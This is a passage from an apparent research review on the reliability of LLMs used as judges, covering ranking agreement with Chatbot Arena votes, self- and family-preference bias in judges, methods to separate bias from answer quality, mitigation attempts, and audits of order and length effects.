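Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested 12 judges on 18 systems. With Arena-Hard's prompts, GPT-4-turbo's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's. (Spearman's correlation is another measure of how similar two rankings are, also from −1 to 1.) With prompts from AlpacaEval, an older benchmark, the correlation was 0.91. Other judges' correlations depended much more on the prompts. Qwen2.5-72B's was 0.84 with Arena-Hard's prompts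 and 0.49 with AlpacaEval's.

Small format changes also mattered. On AlpacaEval, letting the judge say "much better", "slightly better" or "tie" instead of just naming a winner cut GPT-4o's correlation from 0.88 to 0.66 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.90 to 0.50.

They then recalculated tau using only systems with similar Arena ratings, leaving out pairs that the human votes could not reliably separate. Almost every judge did much worse. For GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, tau was about 0.25 lower when the ratings differed by no more than about 40 points, a gap at which people prefer the stronger system about 56% of the time. Some decline is inevitable because narrow leads are easier to reverse, but developers often care about close pairs, such as two versions of the same model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *The Progress Illusion* that researchers establish a judge's reliability under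 conditions quite unlike those of model development.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the judges that are most accurate on single comparisons produce the best rankings. They ordered the judges once by accuracy and once by ranking quality, using the same human verdicts from the AlpacaFarm dataset. The two orders differed substantially, even though the prompts and answers were also the same.

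### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim avoided JuStRank's mismatch by having judges read the same answers as the voters. They took 4,000 battles from Arena's 2025 data, covering 33 pairs among nine systems. They showed judges the answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. One hypothesis they preregistered, before seeing any results, was that judges would agree poorly with people on single battles (median kappa below 0.6) but still rank the systems well (median tau above 0.8).

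The first half was right and the second half was wrong. The median kappa was 0.22 and the median tau was 0.67.

| Judge | Developer | Kappa | Agreement when the judge picked a winner | Tau | System pairs in a different order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
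| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters, because Han and Kim left out battles that the voter had called a tie, so every tie by a judge counts as an error. Flash-Lite called ties in 15% of battles, which would have limited its kappa to about 0.74 even if all its other verdicts had been right. The fourth column of the table corrects for this with an estimate based on each judge's kappa and tie rate, which assumes that voters chose the left and right answers about equally often. By this estimate, Luna was barely better than chance.

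The judges with the highest kappas also produced the best rankings, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found, although five judges are too few to prove much. The larger Claude models did worse than the cheaper Claude Haiku. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with its reasoning turned off.

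### Why tau could not identify the kind of error

Han and Kim simulated judges that made random errors but had the same tie and agreement rates as the real judges. As noted in the Favi-Score section, every real judge's tau fell within the range the simulations produced.

With only 36 pairs to put in order, the range was too wide to settle whether the real errors were random. For example, suppose people prefer one system to another by 60 battles to 40, a lead of 20 points. A judge with Luna's agreement and tie rates, making random errors, would on average give that system a lead of little more than 1 point. With about 120 battles per pair, chance moves the lead by up to 16 points in either direction. Such a judge's ranking could be very good or very bad, so we can learn little from Luna's tau of 0.17 about why it disagreed with people.

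In a more informative part of the study, Han and Kim took the 23 pairs on which people gave one system a lead of at least 20 points. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles and found the smallest size at which at least 95% of the samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes.

| Source of verdicts | 25 were enough | 50 were enough | 100 were enough | None of these was enough |
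|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 15 pairs | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

For most pairs, Flash-Lite and Haiku needed no more verdicts than the voters did, and sometimes fewer, which would be unlikely if their errors were random. Passing the test with 25 verdicts takes a lead of roughly 30 points. Voters did not pass on eight pairs, so their leads there were probably between 20 and 32 points. Random errors at Flash-Lite's rate would have cut those leads to about 7 to 11 points, yet Flash-Lite passed on at least seven of the eight. Its disagreements with individual voters must have mostly favoured the system that voters preferred overall, which is another example of decisiveness.

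Collecting more verdicts from Opus, Sonnet and Luna often did not help. On a quarter to two-thirds of the pairs, these judges either favoured the wrong system or split their verdicts so evenly that 100 were not enough to settle the winner. Han and Kim conclude that choosing the right judge matters more than collecting more verdicts, and that the way to identify that judge is with a small set of human labels.

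### Which developers' models the judges favoured

The next table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each developer's models scored on average with each judge's verdicts than with human votes. A win scores 100, a tie 50 and a loss 0. Each figure uses only battles in which exactly one of the two systems came from that developer. The last column gives the figure for the judge's own developer minus the average of the other four, with a 95% interval.

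| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own developer minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 (14.1 to 21.1) |
| Sonnet | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 (9.8 to 16.3) |
| Haiku | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 (−16.7 to −10.5) |
| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 (−8.2 to +0.3) |
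| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 (16.1 to 22.4) |

Flash-Lite's apparent preference for its own developer, Google, is the strongest in the last column, but most of it is probably due to decisiveness. Google and OpenAI had the top four systems in the human ranking and Anthropic had the bottom three, so any decisive judge would raise Google's scores and lower Anthropic's. Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows almost the same pattern, and Flash-Lite favoured Google only 3 points more than Haiku did.

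The results for Opus and Sonnet look more like family preference. Both judges favoured Anthropic's models, which voters ranked last, and placed Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while voters placed it seventh. Random errors can also help weak systems, but they should have hurt Google's strong ones, which both judges favoured too. However, Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's models far more than either did. Random errors could account for all of Luna's 24.5 points only if people had preferred Anthropic's models in about a quarter of these battles. Perhaps some LLM judges, whoever made them, favour a quality in Anthropic's answers that voters do not. Separating this from family preference requires experiments that control for answer quality.

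Unlike tau, this table shows systematic disagreement, because each figure pools between 870 and 2,163 battles. It can't show whether the judges or the voters are right.

### Asking a second judge

Developers without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs where human votes gave a statistically significant winner. They counted how many of these pairs the judge also gave a significant winner for (coverage), and how often that winner matched the voters' (precision). With two judges, a pair counted only if both found the same significant winner.

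| Judge or judges | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Luna | 14 of 23 | 7 of 14 |
| Flash-Lite and Haiku | 23 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 of 23 | 7 of 8 |
| Opus | 17 of 23 | 15 of 17 |
| Sonnet | 19 of 23 | 17 of 19 |
| Majority of all five | 21 of 23 | 20 of 21 |

Requiring two of the three cheaper judges to agree raised precision from 80% to 90% on average, as the researchers had predicted. But all of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Flash-Lite and Haiku made the same single mistake, so checking one against the other did not catch it. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna left no conclusion on 15 of the 23 pairs, and the remaining conclusions were slightly less reliable than those of the better judge alone.

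Someone without human votes would not know which of these situations they were in. If two judges disagree, at least one of them is probably unreliable for the task, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Han and Kim had planned to include a fourth cheap judge but dropped it after seeing the Anthropic judges' results, citing logistical reasons. With only three judges in this test, the average gain depends entirely on how bad Luna was.

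The judges also tended to disagree with voters on the same battles. When all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, versus the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Shared bias could cause this, but so could unusual votes, because each battle has only one voter and good judges will all disagree with an odd choice. Across whole pairs of systems, where odd votes tend to cancel out, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

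### Arena's figure for self-preference

Arena (2026), the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, published the analysis *Self-Preference of AI Judges* on September 30. Han and Kim explain that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of related models.

According to Arena's summary, LLM judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". As worded, the 70% is a relative increase over how often people prefer those responses, not the share of battles in which judges pick their own. A judge would prefer its own responses in 51% of battles if people preferred them in 30%, and in 85% if people preferred them in 50%. The summary doesn't give the human or the judge rate, so the gap in percentage points is unclear.

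Human voters are also an imperfect baseline for measuring self-preference. Han and Kim report that judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Some of the 70% could therefore reflect tastes that LLMs share, and comparing each judge with the other eleven would help separate those tastes from a preference for its own answers. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Unanimous judges therefore can't replace a voter, but they weren't necessarily wrong in the other 39.4% of battles.

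### When errors cancel out

Optimists about LLM judges expect errors on single comparisons to average out in the ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that if a judge passes or fails each answer and behaves the same way for every system, its verdicts contain enough information to rank the systems correctly. This follows from the formula in the section on statistical theory, because the better system always has the higher expected pass rate as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

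The guarantee fails once there are three or more levels of quality. Suppose answers can be bad, mediocre or good, worth 0, 1 and 2 points. One system's answers are all mediocre, for an average of 1. Another system's answers are 45% good and 55% bad, for an average of 0.9. The judge recognizes good and mediocre answers perfectly but mistakes half of the bad ones for mediocre. It gives the second system an average of 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 1.175, which is higher than the first system's 1, so the worse system wins even though the judge treated both alike. Many of the judges in JuStRank used scales with five or more levels.

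Real judges also break the condition of treating every system alike. Luna's verdicts raised the scores of Anthropic's models and lowered everyone else's, and more battles would not average out this bias.

The optimistic view holds for some judges but not others. Flash-Lite and Haiku disagreed with voters in about three out of ten of their decisive verdicts, yet ordered only 2 of 36 pairs of systems differently from the human ranking, a smaller share than the best judge in JuStRank. Luna ordered 15 of the 36 pairs differently on the same battles. Without the human votes, nobody would have known which judges ranked the systems well. These results come from nine 2025 systems and one prompt, so they may not carry over to the next set of models.

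## Experiments that separate self-preference from real quality

An LLM judge that usually picks its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Arena and Han and Kim used human votes to distinguish bias from quality, but this works only to the extent that voters' preferences reflect quality. Other researchers have tried to measure quality separately or hold it fixed.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, set out the problem with the Bradley–Terry formula. If δ is the true quality gap between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards its own answers, then

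P(judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b)).

If the judge picks its own answers 60% of the time, δ + b is about 0.41. That sum could come entirely from quality (δ), entirely from bias (b), or from any mixture of the two, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge will not separate them.

### Training a judge to recognize its own text

An early approach changed the judge and kept the answers fixed. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own news summaries. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. If the summaries stay the same while the preference changes, quality can't explain the change. But fine-tuning may alter more than recognition, and the result does not show how biased an ordinary judge is.

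*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeats the summary experiments on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with a control. It uses cases where GPT-5 rated the judge's own summary worse than a rival's. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summary a 49% chance of being the better one. When that summary was replaced with another model's, which had also lost to the rival, GPT-4 gave the replacement a chance 18 percentage points higher. In all four tests, the judge rated the replacement higher than its own summary, by 18 to 23 points. These judges seem to have been harder on their own poor summaries than on other models', though this does not refute the link between self-recognition and self-preference.

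### Questions with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided the need for a quality rating by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, where a script can check who is right. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The main measures use only questions that exactly one of the two models got right:

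- legitimate self-preference = the share of the judge's picks of its own answer in which that answer was right
- harmful self-preference = the share of questions only the opponent got right on which the judge still picked its own answer

Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the judge was right on 95 and the opponent on 5. The judge picks its own answer on 93 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5. Its legitimate rate is 96%, because it was right in 93 of the 97 cases where it picked itself. Its harmful rate is 80%, because it picked itself on 4 of the 5 questions it got wrong. Both rates can be high because they have different denominators.

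The effect on the ranking is much smaller than you would expect from the 80% figure. The judge makes four errors in its own favour and two against itself, so it counts 97 wins for itself instead of 95.

These are some of the results on 500 mathematics problems, averaged over the seven opponents:

| Judge | Picked its own answer, all problems | Legitimate rate | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9% | 51.8% | 32.7% |
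| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3% | 96.6% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5% | 81.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5% | 93.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |

Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were right. But when a model's own answer was wrong, strong models tended to prefer it more often than weak models did. On the multiple-choice questions, the rate of this harmful self-preference rose from 30% for the smallest Llama to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B.

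The 86% average for Qwen2.5 72B is unreliable because it gives each opponent equal weight, including five weaker ones that probably solved very few of the problems Qwen had missed. The rate was 100% against those five and 53% against GPT-4o. In their re-run, Roytburg and colleagues got 54% from only 20 examples.

The harmful rates also can't come from the same verdicts as the overall rates. Qwen2.5 3B picked its own solution over GPT-4o's on just 6 of the 500 problems, yet its harmful rate against GPT-4o was 36%. If both figures came from the same verdicts, GPT-4o could have solved at most about 17 problems that the much smaller model got wrong. Perhaps the judges could not call a tie when the harmful rates were measured. Whatever the reason, Chen, Wei and colleagues' comparison of the 86% with Qwen's overall 55% is unreliable.

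### Would the judge pick anyone's wrong answer?

A judge that gets 12 as its own answer will pick whichever solution arrives at 12, no matter who wrote it. A strong model is least able to judge answers to the questions it gets wrong. This could explain why strong models stick to their wrong answers, which Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

The control that Roytburg and colleagues used can separate this from self-preference:

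excess = judge's vote for its own wrong answer − its vote for another model's wrong answer,

with both wrong answers facing the same right one. They applied it to 37,448 comparisons from four earlier lines of research, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

That average includes negative values, so it understates the bias of the judges that have one. On the multiple-choice questions, larger Qwen2.5 models favoured their own wrong answers more, even after the control. The excess rose steadily from 3 points for the 3B model to 19 for the 72B model.

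The comparison assumes that, authorship aside, the judge would be equally likely to favor either wrong answer. If the judge makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, and the other model made a different one, the excess will include the effect of that repeated mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only control answers that were wrong in the same way, and got similar but less precise results. The control can also remove too much, because a preference for a whole model family will cancel out if the other wrong answer comes from a related model.

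### Other LLMs as the measure of quality

A script can't check answers to open-ended questions, so Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three "gold" judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a stand-in for quality. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give those answers. They measured it on 500 prompts from each of three datasets.

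Subtracting the gold judges' preference rate from the model's own can reverse the apparent result. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, which alone would suggest slight self-preference. But the gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen favored its own answers 2.2 percentage points less often than they did.

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the bias score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. But random errors help the weaker system, as the section on the Favi-Score showed. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time, so if they deserved to win 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without any preference for itself.

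Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same answers and gold verdicts:

| Judge | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest model's judgments were close to chance no matter who wrote the answer. The larger models made fewer mistakes but favoured their own answers more, which is the opposite of the original conclusion.

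Both sets of results depend on the gold judges. If the gold judges like the same features as the judge being tested, such as a confident tone, the shared preference cancels out and the DBG score is too low. The three gold judges agreed with each other on 81% to 87% of comparisons, but judges with a common bias would also agree. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people rate 100 comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and the people agreed with the gold verdicts 74% of the time. The win rates from the people and the gold judges differed by only 1.5 to 3 points, but with so few comparisons, the check could have missed a bias of up to about 10 points.

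### Adjusting for human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. The researchers fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + λ × (1 if a related model wrote it) + error.

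Leniency and β differ from judge to judge, so giving every answer a high score does not make a judge look biased. Self-preference is γ, the bonus a judge gives its own answers when human ratings are equal. With a leniency of zero, a β of 0.8 and a γ of 0.25, an answer that people rate 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, around 0.02 when average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, but they were about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

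Noise in the human ratings could produce a similar pattern. If r is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real quality, the regression adds roughly

(1 − r) × β × (average quality of the judge's answers − average quality of the others)

to the estimate of γ. With r at 0.5 and β at 1, a judge whose answers are really 0.04 better than average would appear to have a self-preference of 0.02. A weak model would appear to dislike its own work, as Llama 3 8B did. This calculation isn't in the paper, but Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates.

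The ratings were probably quite noisy. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28, although all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. When the researchers removed the two weakest models, the self-preference estimates shrank slightly, as noise would also cause them to do. Noise is less likely to explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models in the set, also favoured itself. The main results held when scores from judges in other model families replaced the human ratings, though LLMs may share tastes that people don't.

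### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove the quality gap without human labels. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and

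bias = share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times − baseline.

The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers written by two other models. One answer in each pair is designated the target, and the baseline is how often the judge picks it in both orders.

| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
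| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Yang and colleagues' results show that a good judge can still be biased, but they don't establish that capable models are often more biased, as the paper emphasizes. The paper measured judging ability by how often a model picked the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Of the 13 models that did so at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured other models and three did neither. Across all 20 models, the correlation between judging ability and bias works out at 0.17, or 0.34 if only the size of the bias counts. With so few models, neither is distinguishable from zero.

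The matched pairs may not be equal in quality. The two benchmark judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the gap allowed between answers treated as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, three experts grouped answers of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. If a strong model's answers are slightly better than the ones they are matched with, the model will seem to favour itself. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored well for quality and had the most negative bias, so unequal quality cannot be the whole explanation.

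The baseline also corrects only for verdicts that change with the order of the answers. Yang and colleagues say that it removes general preferences, such as one for a certain style. But either answer in a baseline pair is equally likely to be the target, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat favors bullet points and uses a lot of them, its score will include that preference, even if it would favor another model's bullet points just as much.

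### Comparing every judge with every other

One way to identify a judge's unusual taste is to compare its scores with other judges' scores for the same text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that can read images. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, then each scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

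Their method, Philautia-Eval (from the Greek for self-love), puts the average scores in a 12×12 table, with one column per judge and one row per caption writer. It makes two adjustments:

1. It rescales each column to the same mean and spread, so that lenient and strict judges are comparable.
2. It rescales each row in the same way, so that good and bad caption writers are comparable.

The remainder is how much higher a judge rates a writer than the other judges do. The table's diagonal shows how each model rates its own captions.

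All twelve diagonal scores were positive, both with and without reference captions. If judges did not favor their own captions, each score would be about as likely to be negative as positive, and the chance of twelve positives would be roughly 1 in 4,000. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL to 3.02 for InternVL2.5. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption about a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

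The scores are in units of the disagreement among judges, so they do not show how many points a model adds to its own captions. With twelve judges, the maximum score is about 3.3. InternVL's 3.02 could reflect a small bonus on captions that the other eleven judges rated almost identically. One outlying judge can also distort a row. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions so low that excluding its ratings raised Qwen's score from 0.49 to 0.93.

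Differences in judging ability might explain some of the positive scores. A strong model that judges well will rate its good captions higher than the average judge does, and a weak model that judges badly may not notice how poor its own captions are. The method also can't detect a bias that all twelve judges share, because it compares them only with each other.

### Preference for related models

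Barring a model from judging its own answers does not remove family preference, because the model can still judge answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies panels with this rule. In the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Claude and GPT judges gave extra credit to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Han and Kim's figures for Claude Opus and Sonnet also suggest family preference, although voters' tastes could explain part of them.

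Judges can also favour related models from other companies. Four of the models in the caption study were built on Qwen language models, including some from other developers. Of their 12 ratings of one another, 9 were positive after both adjustments, the second-highest count for any group of four among the twelve models. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models that had inherited parts of its training. Koyama and colleagues also found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, but could not identify the cause because the companies have not disclosed enough about the training data.

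### Possible causes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognizes its own work and rewards it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this by having models rate selections instead of generated text, which removed writing style as a factor. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A judge's belief about authorship can be enough to change its score. Most evaluations hide the author, though, so the judge would have to recognize its own style for this bias to occur.

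A judge could also favor its own text because the wording is familiar, without recognizing the text as its own. A language model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, and a judge using the same model will also assign that text high probability. Earlier studies found that LLM judges overrate such text, and Koyama and colleagues suggest that this explains the bias in their data. It would also explain family preference, since related models are likely to assign high probability to the same phrases.

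Chen, Wang and colleagues measured attention, which is how heavily a model weights each part of its input, in two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that each version gave more attention to its own answers than the other version did. Both versions also gave more attention to the better answers, so the measure is not specific to self-preference.

Shared mistakes are the best-supported explanation for harmful self-preference on questions with a right answer, because most of it also appeared when another model had written the wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues also found that judges were about equally uncertain in both cases, with a correlation of 0.85 between the uncertainty of their votes on their own wrong answers and on other models' wrong answers. Shared mistakes don't explain the rest of the self-preference, and they can't explain label effects.

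### Attempts to reduce it

Several remedies lower the measured bias, but not always by making the judge fairer. Chen, Wei and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. On mathematics problems, this cut the rate of harmful self-preference from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5 32B. Reasoning probably helps a judge notice any wrong answer, including its own. When Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the rate at which judges voted for other models' wrong answers, the benefit of reasoning was inconsistent, and self-preference seemed to increase in Qwen models.

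Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. The narrow questions were meant to reduce the influence of a familiar style. In four models with a strong self-preference, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. Most of that reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three averaged a reduction of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall average was calculated. Asking the same judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

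In experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, rewriting two models' answers in the same style lowered the smaller model's DBG score without reducing its preference for its own answers. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers by Llama 3.1 70B and 8B to be more attractive, the 8B model's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, but it preferred its own answers 49.5% of the time before the rewrite and 49.8% afterwards. The score fell because the gold judges preferred its rewritten answers more often. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations had a similar result. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1, while its preference for its own answers rose slightly, from 44.4% to 45.8%.

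Combining several judges can reduce self-preference. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, and got a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The panel agreed with human raters slightly more than GPT-4o did on one set of captions and slightly less on another. Some combinations increase the bias, though. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 together scored 1.31, worse than GPT-4o alone.

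## Audits of order effects, length effects and repeatability

Answers from two models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences affect a judge's verdict. An audit isolates one feature that should not matter, such as order, length or formatting. The auditor records the judge's verdict on a pair of answers, changes only that feature, and runs the judge again. The share of verdicts that change shows how sensitive the judge is to that feature.

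*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated such edits for 12 possible biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong, newer models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were still highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it covers.

A changed verdict is an error only if the edit did not affect the quality of the answers. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reuses nine of Ye and colleagues' edits. One of them tests whether judges overlook fallacies and makes the better answer worse, so a judge that changes its verdict in response to that edit is right.

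Judges also change some verdicts when the same test is repeated. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which tests the effect of reversing the rating scale, controls for this by running the original test twice. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini matched its original ratings 65% of the time after the reversal and 90% when the test was repeated, so the reversal accounts for 25 points of disagreement. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 76% and 80%. Without the repeat run, the reversal would have seemed to change about a quarter of GPT-5-mini's ratings, when most of those changes were noise.

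### How a taste becomes favouritism

Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, answer with a bulleted list 80% and 30% of the time respectively, whatever the question. People find the two models equally good, never call a tie, and don't care about lists. When only one answer is a list and people prefer the other, the judge picks the list 20% of the time. In all other cases, it agrees with them.

| In 1,000 comparisons | Number | People preferred the non-list answer | Judge wrongly picks the list |
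|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ash's answer is a list | 560 | 280 | 56, all helping Ash |
| Only Birch's answer is a list | 60 | 30 | 6, all helping Birch |
| Both or neither are lists | 380 | – | 0 |

The judge is right 93.8% of the time, but it turns a draw into a 10-point lead for Ash, with a Favi-Score of 100 / 62 = 1.61. It did this without using any information about who wrote each answer.

For evenly matched models like these, the calculation reduces to

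change in margin per comparison = r × (share of Ash's answers with the feature − share of Birch's),

where r is the share of verdicts against the feature that the judge reverses. An audit measures r. The effect on a ranking also depends on the second factor, which is a fact about the models. If Ash and Birch both used lists half the time, the same judge would make 50 errors, 25 in each direction, and the margin wouldn't move.

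Models differ in how they format their answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges and found that most preferred answers in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points, to the same material in plain prose. The style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was never above 0.04. Judges like these would put a model that writes plain paragraphs at a disadvantage.

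Order is different because the benchmark builder controls which answer the judge sees first. A judge's preference for the first answer favours some models only if they come first more often than others. Uneven ordering may partly explain why GPT-3.5 seemed to underrate the human translation ref-B.

### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran the largest audit of order effects, length effects and repeatability so far. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges by nine developers, using three sets of comparisons. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert human preferences. JudgeBench supplied 350 in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 in which one answer is marked as better. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to the same models with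 reasoning on.

The table lists six of the judges. Order reversals are the share of comparisons in which the verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha between identical runs. Figures are for MT-Bench unless the heading names JudgeBench.

| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias | Order reversals | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
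| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 0.958 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 0.954 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 0.992 |

These judges have nearly the same raw agreement on MT-Bench. But on JudgeBench, where a well-written answer can be wrong, Claude Opus 4.6 has about three times the kappa of Llama 3.3 70B.

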